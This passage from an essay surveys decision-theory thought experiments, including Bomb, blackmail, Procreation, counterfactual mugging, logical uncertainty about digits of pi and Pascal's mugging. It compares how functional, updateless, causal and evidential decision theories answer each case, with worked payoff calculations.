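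MacAskill thinks FDT violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent that knows what situation it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome. Expected utility helps an agent deal with uncertainty, and an agent in this position has none. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by replying that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

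Demski replies in the comments that MacAskill starts the problem too late. The problem's description gives the predictor's error rate, so it includes the far more likely outcomes in which an agent disposed to take Left never sees a bomb. Demski argues that we should judge a strategy across all of these outcomes, using the prior. Demski compares an agent that complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

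But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still save its life for $100, and the dispute is about whether it should. The comparison supports having the disposition, which critics of FDT can accept, but it doesn't support acting on it.

MacAskill also objects to judging strategies by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. Going by the prior, it seems they should still choose avocado. Demski answers that the best strategy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This is right, and it shows that an updateless agent can learn from experience. In Bomb, however, the strategy that looks best by the prior requires the agent to do something it knows will kill it.

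Another commenter asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent that does see one knows that it is in the rare case where the predictor erred, and UDT recommends Right. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also saw a bomb, in which case the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it should take Right, because Left will kill it if it is real, and if it is the simulation it will soon stop existing whatever it chooses. UDT cannot give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any individual in them as "me". The commenter concludes that the objection succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not as a theory for AI systems, which need not be given them. A second commenter replies that even a selfish agent would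 have wanted to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes, but agrees that an agent that had failed to do so could rationally choose Right.

Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will find Bomb decisive. But a committed one-boxer already rejects that principle, because leaving the $1,000 beside a visible million violates it. In Bomb, the consequence of violating it is far worse than losing $1,000.

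A defender of plans can also accept MacAskill's verdict that one should take Right in Bomb and still hold that one should leave the visible $1,000. By Gauthier's later test, an agent should keep to a plan only if carrying it out leaves it better off than if it had never had the plan. Someone who takes Left in Bomb ends up far worse off, so the test permits taking Right. Someone who leaves the $1,000 ends up better off, since without the plan they would probably have found an empty box. An agent that applies this test in Bomb will almost always pay $100, because the predictor will foresee that it takes Right, but that is a small loss. Bomb is therefore a strong objection to FDT and to any theory that requires an agent to carry out a strategy however badly it has turned out, but it supports only an exception for such cases, not a general case against following through.

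### Evaluating acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks that a causal decision theorist can keep what is attractive in FDT by evaluating acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately, each by its expected results. He calls this global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because other people can often tell what sort of person one is. Similarly, Parfit's hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act once he is safe.

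Moral philosophers similarly distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but players do better if they also follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill holds that a person with the best disposition will sometimes act irrationally. He sees no contradiction in this, because he is calling only the disposition rational.

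This also gives MacAskill an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask whether a parent should be glad that a daughter follows FDT. He replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope she followed something else. In any case, the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of quick rules, since nobody can calculate expected utilities all day.

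Demski objects that global CDT can also evaluate the output of an algorithm for a given input. In Bomb, the predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent, so the output with the best causal effects is "Left", while the act with the best causal effects is taking Right. Yet the agent takes a box by producing an output, and Demski thinks the two evaluations should agree.

MacAskill can accept that a good disposition may lead to a bad act, and say that an agent that sees the bomb controls only what it does now. His proposal does not refute following through, but it weakens the argument that an act is right because it comes from a profitable disposition. A defender of the act has to show that the evaluations of the disposition and the act must agree, and the profits alone do not show this.

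### Blackmail and Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a more realistic variant of Bomb. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to them again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that he cannot prove FDT wrong here from premises that both sides accept.

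Schwarz's blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, so an FDT agent can end up in this position. One commenter argued that it never could, because the blackmailer would have foreseen its refusal, but that would require a perfect forecaster.

A later commenter replied that if the blackmailer can be wrong, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and let a be the probability that the blackmailer correctly forecasts the victim's response. Someone who would refuse then receives a threat with probability 1 − a, and someone who would pay receives one with probability a. For a demand of d dollars, refusing is the better strategy if

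(1 − a) × $100,000 < a × d.

FDT recommends refusing a $99,000 demand if the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds about 50.3%, but it recommends refusing a $1 demand only if the accuracy exceeds 99.999%. The commenter is therefore right that FDT often recommends paying a trivial sum, but Schwarz needs only one case in which it does not. If the accuracy is 99.9999%, a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average and a policy of paying costs about $1. Refusing therefore saves about 90 cents on average, but it requires a victim who is blackmailed anyway to lose $100,000 rather than pay $1.

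As in Bomb, the strategy has already failed to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent, and Gauthier's later test would again allow the agent to drop it. The objection does not apply to a strategy that has succeeded, such as paying the driver after a rescue.

Schwarz's other case, Procreation, involves no threat. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make their own life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they might well not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and FDT agents in this case lead much worse lives than CDT agents, who remain childless.

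Some commenters thought the story was impossible. If every ancestor faced the same choice, the chain must go back to someone whose existence did not depend on that choice, and that person would have had no reason to have children. Another argued that the father's situation must have differed from the child's, which would break the link between their decisions. Schwarz answered that the story requires only a reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. That belief could be mistaken without being contradictory.

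A third objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the FDT agent follows the same decision theory as its father and the CDT agent does not. If every agent's father had followed the same theory as the agent, CDT agents would seldom be born. That would make FDT look more successful, but it would not show that having children does the FDT agent any good, because its father has already made his choice.

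Procreation resembles a Newcomb problem in which the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. No commitment the agent could make would influence its father, and the story doesn't include the agent ever adopting a plan to have children. The case is therefore an objection to FDT but not to resolute choice, because it targets FDT's further claim that an agent should choose as if it were also settling what others who followed the same theory did before it existed.

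Schwarz adds that agents can get the benefits of refusing blackmail without following FDT. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be exposed than pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. A CDT agent that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz would give values of this kind to an agent designed to do well in a world like ours, although it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

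One critic objected that Schwarz's proposal to change the agent's values abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The critic thought that thought experiments should test a decision theory as programmers test code, by fixing the goals and checking whether the theory leads to the strategy with the highest score. Schwarz replied that someone must first decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails every test in his post. His proposal explains how refusing to pay could have become common among people, but not what an agent without pride should do.

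### Predictors that could exist

Many of these stories rely on predictors that nobody could build. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a less accurate predictor could exist today, and that an agent facing it should take both boxes.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by features such as education, height, birthplace or brain volume, and uses statistics on how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

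Collecting the statistics would be expensive and require some deception, because the first participants would have to believe the predictor was more accurate than it yet was. Participants must also know too little to work out the forecast themselves, because someone who knows their category and how the predictor treats it is in much the same position as someone who can see into the box.

To show that two-boxing is rational here, Neal starts with the smoking lesion, where most people agree that one should smoke. He then describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every participant's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know only that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box. If someone considers both equally likely and sees themselves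 as typical, deciding to take one box will make them 80% confident that the million is there, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, which gives them a good answer to the question of why they aren't rich.

Neal thinks prediction by category works the same way, but with more groups and a more obscure set of common causes. He argues that if participants knew exactly how their choices were connected to the forecast, they would see that they should take both boxes, whatever the connection was, so they should take both even if they don't know it. Ahmed rejects this last step. An agent's choice is evidence about the box before the agent learns the connection but not afterwards, so the agent faces two different problems. He thinks arguments like Neal's assume that such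 evidence is irrelevant to the choice, which EDT denies. Neal's examples make the causal view more intuitive, but they don't resolve this disagreement.

Neal thinks that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. He assumes that the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the real person. A participant might therefore be the simulation. If they care about the real person either way, they have the same reason to take one box as Demski's agent, which might exist only in the forecast. Neal assigns a probability of one half to being the real person and one half to being the simulation. One-boxing then has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than two-boxing, so CDT recommends it. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both kinds of case.

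He also argues that ordinary prediction methods could not produce Newcomb Insurance. An agent that uses CDT to choose a whole plan in this case keeps changing its mind. When it leans towards two boxes, it expects that the predictor foresaw this, which makes one box look better, and when it leans towards one box, two look better. Its final choice is effectively random, so statistics about groups of people cannot predict it. Neal thinks that if the predictor simulated the agent's thoughts instead, CDT and EDT would agree on a sensible choice, and nobody could say the agent should have done otherwise. If he is right, Ahmed's case is a weaker objection to CDT than it first appears.

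Neal's argument does not refute following through on a strategy, because his predictor usually gives an agent no reason to adopt a one-boxing strategy. Resolving in advance to take one box does not change anyone's birthplace or brain volume, so it does not make the million more likely. CDT then favours two-boxing both in advance and at the moment of choice, and FDT probably does too. MacAskill objects to FDT with the example of a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and so does not run the agent's algorithm. Demski replies that one-boxing may not be the right response to such weak methods of prediction.

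The conflict arises again when a realistic predictor responds to the agent's own intentions. The driver in Parfit's story does not need to simulate anyone's thoughts, and a traveller who is disposed to pay has a better chance of rescue even if the driver is often wrong. Neal's defence of CDT implies that the traveller should keep the money once he is safe, but it gives no reason to doubt that being willing to pay was the better strategy in the desert.

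## Should you pay a predictor after losing a coin toss?

An agent that leaves the visible $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem still gets $1 million, and a traveller who pays the driver survives. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a predictor tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the agent has lost, then asks for $100. If the agent had won, the predictor would have paid it $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after a loss. The predictor never lies, and it can work out what the agent would do in situations that don't occur.

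Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the deal only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. It will never meet the predictor again, and paying will change nothing else in the world. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, each in its own branch of reality. Nesov's coin lands the same way in practically every branch, so no other version of the agent receives the $10,000.

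### What paying is worth

Before the toss, each result has a probability of one half. With a perfect predictor, the two strategies are worth:

- paying after a loss: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950
- refusing after a loss: $0

Now let a be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts what the agent would do. After a win, an agent that would have paid receives the $10,000 with probability a, and an agent that would have refused receives it by mistake with probability 1 − a. The values become:

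- paying after a loss: ½ × a × $10,000 − ½ × $100
- refusing after a loss: ½ × (1 − a) × $10,000

Paying is the better strategy if a × $20,000 exceeds $10,100, which means the predictor's accuracy, a, must be above 0.505. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. But once the agent has lost the toss, paying costs it $100 however accurate the predictor is.

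| | Pay | Refuse | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, perfect predictor | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Before the toss, 99% accuracy | $4,900 | $50 | $4,850 |
| Before the toss, 50.5% accuracy | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| After a lost toss | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |

An agent that knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay, so that refusing would cost more than paying. A CDT agent would sign such a contract if it could do so before the predictor made its forecast. The dispute is about whether an agent that signed no contract should pay.

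### Why this is harder than Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the same agent usually makes the sacrifice and enjoys the reward. In counterfactual mugging, the sacrifice comes after losing a coin toss and the reward comes after winning it, so no agent ever experiences both. Someone who pays gets nothing in return and would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

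Even with a perfect predictor, half of all agents who follow a strategy of paying in counterfactual mugging lose the toss and end up $100 poorer. In Bomb, by contrast, an agent that follows the strategy that looked best in advance is harmed only if the predictor makes a mistake, so a perfect predictor would eliminate the harm.

The argument from wealth is also harder to use here than in Newcomb's problem. Payers are richer than refusers on average, but among agents that have lost the toss, every refuser is $100 richer than every payer. A one-boxer who finds the million can cite it in support of one-boxing, while a payer who lost can cite only the money that other payers received after winning, or that it would have received if it had won.

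Defenders of sticking to plans disagree about whether to pay. Gauthier's later test permits refusing, since an agent with no plan to pay would have lost the same toss and kept its $100. A perfect predictor would foresee the refusal, so an agent that applies the test would get nothing after a win. McClennen's resolute agent would pay if it had planned to, since its plan allowed for a lost toss, but the agent in Nesov's case never made a plan.

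Others had discussed similar cases before. Gary Drescher argued that an agent could have reason to leave the $1,000 beside a large box that it can see is empty, if the predictor fills the large box only for agents that would take only that box whether it looked full or empty. A commenter on Nesov's post noted that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar problem devised by someone called Korff.

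### From an open problem to updateless decision theory

A CDT agent keeps the $100 because paying cannot cause anything good. An EDT agent keeps it too. It already knows that it lost the toss, so paying would be evidence only that it was $100 poorer, not that it had won.

Timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky was developing at the time, also failed in this case. It recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in the desert. But *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) lists problems that the theory could not solve, including a version of Nesov's case with a payment of $1,000 and a reward of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, because an agent that expected many such deals would rewrite itself to pay, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. When the predictor asks for the money, the agent already knows that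 it will not get the million. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, but he could not state this as a formal rule.

Wei Dai supplied one less than four weeks later in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which introduces what became updateless decision theory and uses counterfactual mugging as its first worked example. Dai models the agent as an AI's decision algorithm, S, whose input is everything the AI has seen and remembers, and models the world as a program that may run S in several places.

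In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the AI starts with $100. If it loses the toss, the program runs S and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". If it wins, the program runs the predictor's model of S on the input "lost" and adds $10,000 if the model returns "pay". With a perfect model, an S that pays ends up with $0 after a loss and $10,100 after a win, an average of $5,050. An S that refuses has $100 either way, which is again $4,950 less on average. If the model may be wrong, S has to examine the model and estimate how much the forecast depends on S's own output.

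Dai's second example shows how an updateless algorithm learns. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red and scores points for accuracy. Its best strategy is to state the proportion of red balls still in the urn, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated on each draw would give the same answers. The two agents behave differently only if what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another, as in counterfactual mugging.

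Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on perhaps having solved one of his open problems. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, and claimed only to have made it easier to understand.

Dai's rule describes what an updateless agent does, but an agent that has just lost the toss can still ask why it should follow the rule. Defenders of paying have given several reasons.

### Future encounters

Yudkowsky argues for paying on the grounds that the agent may face similar deals later. With a perfect predictor, an agent that expects ten more such deals gains $49,500 on average from being a payer. A CDT agent can accept this, but it doesn't follow that it should pay for the toss it has already lost. If the predictor examines how the agent reasons at the time of each deal, the agent can keep its $100 now and become a payer afterwards. If the predictor goes by the agent's record, paying now is an investment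 in later deals, and CDT recommends it.

Neither consideration applies to Nesov's agent, which will never meet the predictor again. Yet many people's willingness to pay seems to depend on something like repetition. One commenter on Nesov's post offered an everyday equivalent in which a company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each for a single prize of $10,000, and ninety-eight have already lost. While you are away, your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Readers replied that they would owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others pointed out that you have a long relationship with Bob and want him to do you such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who would not have repaid him.

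Another commenter replaced the $100 payment with the murder of fifteen people. A reader who imagined a world where everyone faced such predictors felt much less uncomfortable about the killing, and concluded that part of what had seemed a purely ethical constraint was social. These reactions are poor evidence about a one-time deal between strangers with nobody watching.

### The chance of being the predictor's simulation

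The predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent in so much detail that the simulation cannot tell it is not the real agent. An agent that hears the request for $100 would then have to consider that it might be the simulation, and that the real agent has won the toss. Let h be the probability of this, and suppose the agent cares about the real agent's money. Paying is better if

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100,

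or h > 0.0099. If the predictor runs one simulation after a win and none after a loss, h is one half. Paying then has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the toss. CDT therefore recommends paying, just as it tells Demski's agent to leave the $1,000 if it might exist only in the forecast.

This reason still applies if the deal is unique, but it depends on how the predictor works. Nesov says that the predictor can compute what the agent would do, which need not involve a simulation that has experiences. He also says that paying will change nothing else in reality. An agent that believes this about its own payment knows that it is not the simulation. As in Bomb, a simulation that cares only about itself also gains nothing by paying.

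The argument also matches the strategy's value before the toss partly by luck. Suppose the predictor asks for $101, offers only $100, and runs two simulations after a win. The strategy of paying now loses 50 cents on average. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be the real agent or either simulation might calculate ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33 and pay. It gets the right answer only if it credits each simulation with half the reward, which gives ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, a loss of about 33 cents. So the argument needs a rule for dividing the credit between copies, and the obvious way to choose one is to check which rule matches the best strategy.

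### Concern for the self that won

An agent might also pay because it cares about the self that would have won. Suppose it values a dollar in the branch that did not happen c times as much as a dollar in its own. With a perfect predictor and Nesov's stakes, it should pay if c × $10,000 exceeds $100, or c > 0.01. If the reward were only $101, c would have to exceed about 0.99.

Such concern would be easy to understand if the coin were quantum and the many-worlds interpretation were true, because the payer would be giving up $100 so that someone very like it could have $10,000. Nesov's coin is deterministic, which rules this out, so the payer has to care about someone who doesn't exist.

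Caring about what might have been is at least coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies choices between policies when the decision-maker also cares about what would have happened under other decisions. For example, a doctor might value a patient's recovery more if the patient would have died without treatment. The paper shows that such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The result concerns alternative decisions, not alternative coin tosses, and involves no predictors. It helps answer the charge that anyone who pays must be confused, but it does not show that anyone must have these preferences.

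A self-interested agent may reply that it cares only about its actual branch, which is also a consistent attitude. It can accept that the paying strategy is worth $4,950 on average and point out that this average includes a world it knows it is not in.

Supporters of paying have tried to show that an agent that considers only how the coin actually landed can end up with less money even in that outcome. In a symmetric version of the problem, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases always ends up with $9,900, while one that refuses in both cases always ends up with nothing.

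This is a good objection to a general rule of ignoring such branches, but it doesn't settle Nesov's case. In the symmetric version, payers are better off in their actual branch, so an agent that cares only about that branch has a reason to want to be a payer. An EDT agent may also pay when asked, if it takes paying after heads as evidence that it would have paid after tails. Neither reason applies to an agent that has lost Nesov's toss.

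A related argument uses a side bet. Suppose an agent that would pay after losing the toss bets $5,050 beforehand, at even odds, that it will lose. If it wins the toss, it receives $10,000 and loses the bet. If it loses the toss, it wins the bet and pays $100. Either way, it is $4,950 richer. An agent that would refuse to pay cannot guarantee a profit by betting on the coin, because it would lose on one result whatever it gained on the other. But the payer can place this bet only if it knows about the deal in advance, in which case it could also have bound itself to pay. Concern for the self that won can therefore give an agent a reason to pay in a unique deal, but only if the agent happens to have that concern.

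### Consistency with an earlier judgement

A commenter on Nesov's post asks readers to imagine the predictor telling them that it would have given them $10,000, but it simulated them and they refused to pay. They would then wish they had been the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that they should want to be that sort of person while both results of the coin toss are possible, so when the predictor asks for the money, "you'd better bloody well do X", which here means paying. Another reader replies that only one result is still possible, because the coin has already landed.

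A judgement that the agent actually made before the toss can matter, at least to a resolute agent. But Nesov's agent hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so paying would make it consistent only with a judgement it *would* have made. The question is then why that hypothetical judgement, made without knowing the result, should take priority over the agent's actual judgement, made after learning it.

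One argument for paying is that agents who pay do better on average. Critics call this circular, because the average includes the branch in which the agent won, and the dispute is about whether that branch should count. Defenders reply that people study decision theory to guide choices they have not yet made. A reader has not yet lost any toss, so it is natural to count both branches, which makes paying the better policy. This gives the reader a good reason to resolve now to pay if offered such a deal. The reader then has a plan, however, which Nesov's agent lacks. Defenders can add that every agent has a history, in which evolution or a designer shaped its dispositions in advance. But even if someone else had reason to give the agent a disposition to pay, that does not by itself give the agent a reason to act on it.

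Another answer appeals to how agents would change themselves. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) considers agents whose values refer to themselves and their own position in the world. Such an agent often has reason to rewrite itself to be updateless and to drop values of this kind. Most later agents would then descend from agents that had done so, and the commenter finds it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it. But a CDT agent can favour rewriting itself solely for the effects on future deals, and it would not make itself pay for a toss it had already lost.

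When the deal is unique, consistency can therefore give an agent a reason to pay only if the agent resolved in advance to pay in such cases, or already accepts that it should follow the strategy that looked best by its prior.

### No-mega, who rewards refusers

Whether paying is the better strategy also depends on which predictors exist. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who predicts what the agent would have done in counterfactual mugging if the two had never met. No-mega gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay and nothing to agents that would have paid. It doesn't ask for anything or offer any choice.

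Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Nesov's predictor, and that an agent can commit to paying or refusing before opening it. Committing to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and committing to refuse is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy if p is below 4,950 ÷ 14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter put the threshold at 9/29, or about 0.31, but assumed that paying costs $1,000.

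Yudkowsky answered that he could respond to No-mega only if he knew about it, so he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do with that knowledge. So an updateless agent can allow for No-mega when choosing its strategy, but this doesn't help against No-mega as described, which rewards people for refusing when they had no reason to refuse.

Several readers thought No-mega was irrelevant, because an agent facing Nesov's predictor can see which of the two it has met. One of the critics objected that an updateless agent is not supposed to use this information to revise its prior. The reply was that the agent's strategy can still prescribe different acts for different situations. When the agent considers what to do if Nesov's predictor asks for $100, No-mega matters only if it might also exist and reward refusal in that situation. The prior probability that Nesov's predictor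 appears should be far higher than the probability that it appears while No-mega is secretly watching. A hidden being that rewards payers might equally exist, and the two possibilities would roughly cancel out. The critic accepted this argument.

No-mega is therefore about as strong an objection as Newcomb's Revenge, and a supporter of paying can again choose the strategy using a prior that includes both kinds of being. No-mega is a stronger objection to making a general resolution today. The commenter who made this objection expected to meet neither being and saw no reason to commit either way.

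### A card game with the same structure

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant devised a more realistic version of counterfactual mugging, partly because the original can feel like a trick. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. Bob is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They will play only once.

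Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, so she would have lost a dollar if she had drawn a high card. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states ½, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws.

| Alice's strategy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
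|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the draw, Alice should want to commit visibly to keeping her card hidden. If she then draws a low card, she can save 25 cents by showing it. Hiding it is like paying the predictor, because she gives up 25 cents to follow a strategy that would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high card.

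Alice can do better by never showing her card even if Bob is fallible. Suppose he always assigns probability a to the truth about whether she hides low cards. If she does hide them, he will think an unseen card is high with probability 1/(1 + a), and if she doesn't, with probability 1/(2 − a). Never showing a card costs Alice 1/(1 + a)² dollars, and showing low ones costs her ½ × 1/(2 − a)² dollars on average. Never showing is better if a exceeds about 0.76, and one person could plausibly know another that well. The threshold is higher than Nesov's 50.5% because Alice stands to save only three times what she gives up, instead of a hundred times.

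The game shows that a problem like counterfactual mugging can arise without an impossible being who makes strange offers. Anyone who wants to keep a secret has to be willing to stay silent even when the truth would help. The game doesn't give a self-interested Alice a new reason to hide a low card once she has seen it, because she knows she didn't draw the high card. But unlike Nesov's agent, Alice knows the rules before she draws, so she can decide in advance to keep her card hidden, and a resolute Alice would then stick to that decision.

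### When the coin is a digit of pi

An ordinary coin could land either way before it is tossed, but Nesov later replaced the coin with a fact of arithmetic. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay if the digit were even. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so paying seems to be worth $4,950, as it did with the coin.

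*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) describes the resulting tension for the millionth digit. A programmer who can't calculate the digit writes a program that will face the deal with far more computing power. Making the program pay is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the programmer should make it pay. But the program may be able to prove that the digit is even, and then asking it to pay is like asking it to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

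The digit could never have been odd, so "in advance" can only mean before the agent calculated it, and that depends on how much thinking the agent had already done. An agent that could work out the digit before committing itself would never agree to pay. One commenter on the post observes that a CDT agent would not have committed itself to paying when the outcome depended on an obvious truth, and doubts that an updateless agent should pay in such a case either.

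The predictor can forecast how an agent would respond to a lost toss by giving a model of the agent the message "you lost" and checking whether it pays. But an agent that can calculate the digit doesn't need to rely on the message, and it seems able to beat the predictor by paying only if its own calculation gives an odd digit. If the digit is odd, a faithful simulation will also find it odd and pay, so the agent will collect $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent will refuse and keep its $100.

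Nesov's predictor prevents this by replacing the result of the calculation with "even" in its model of the agent, then checking whether the altered agent pays. This works if the digit enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable point. Sceptics asked what the predictor would do if the deal depended on whether 0 is even, since an agent uses facts like this throughout its reasoning. The predictor would have to decide which of the agent's other beliefs to change as well, and different predictors could decide differently. An agent could not choose the best strategy without knowing how the predictor made these changes.

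A commenter on the 2012 post concludes that the problem is not well defined if the agent checks the digit, because when the digit is odd, nothing determines what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. Another suggests that the predictor compare proofs of two statements, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accept the one with the shorter proof. Both follow from the fact that the digit is odd, because a false assumption implies anything. If it is hard to prove that the digit is odd, the shorter proof will usually come from the agent's decision procedure. But if there is a short proof that the digit is odd, both statements may be equally easy to prove, and the agent could lose the reward because of a fact about arithmetic unrelated to its strategy.

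*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to construct probabilities for such cases. Each complete theory, including inconsistent ones, has a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. The quality of a statement is that of the best theory containing it, so a false statement about pi can have a quality above zero. The method has difficulty when the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different.

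The difficulty may come from treating the digit like a coin. Another commenter on the post argues that an updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an ordinary observation only where it is in that collection. When the agent proves something about pi, it learns what the worlds themselves are like, which can change the value of the whole strategy. The commenter does not know how the agent should balance its earlier and later evaluations, but leans towards refusing to pay.

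The agent also has reason to ask why the predictor picked this digit. A predictor that already knew the digits of pi could always pick an even one and collect $100 from every payer. One commenter suggests having the predictor toss an ordinary coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit counts as a loss, and would then pay however obvious the digit was. But the outcome then depends on the coin, so there is again a time before the toss when the agent could still have won.

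## Does a policy of refusing Pascal's mugger survive the mugger's arrival?

In Pascal's mugging, an agent is tempted to abandon a strategy of refusing to pay, rather than a strategy of paying as in counterfactual mugging. Most people would resolve to ignore a stranger who promises a fantastic reward for a few dollars. But when the stranger arrives and states the size of the reward, an expected-value calculation can favour paying.

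### A threat and an offer

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

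Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reasons by a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal counterpart of Occam's razor. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Magic powers take many bits to describe, but a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God, but the mugger's stakes are finite.

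Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. His Pascal values each happy day equally, without limit, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises to repay the wallet's contents twice over, then ten times over, and Pascal declines. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair deal, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). Paying now has an expected gain of

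10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

Someone who accepted this offer every day for eighty years would have about three chances in a trillion of ever receiving the reward. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses such cases against the argument that people should maximise expected utility because it is almost certain to work out best in the long run. Here, refusing is almost certain to work out best, which gives people as much reason to refuse when the mugger arrives as to plan to refuse. But this cannot be the whole answer, because homeowners who insure against fire will almost certainly lose their premiums, and few people think they should stop buying insurance.

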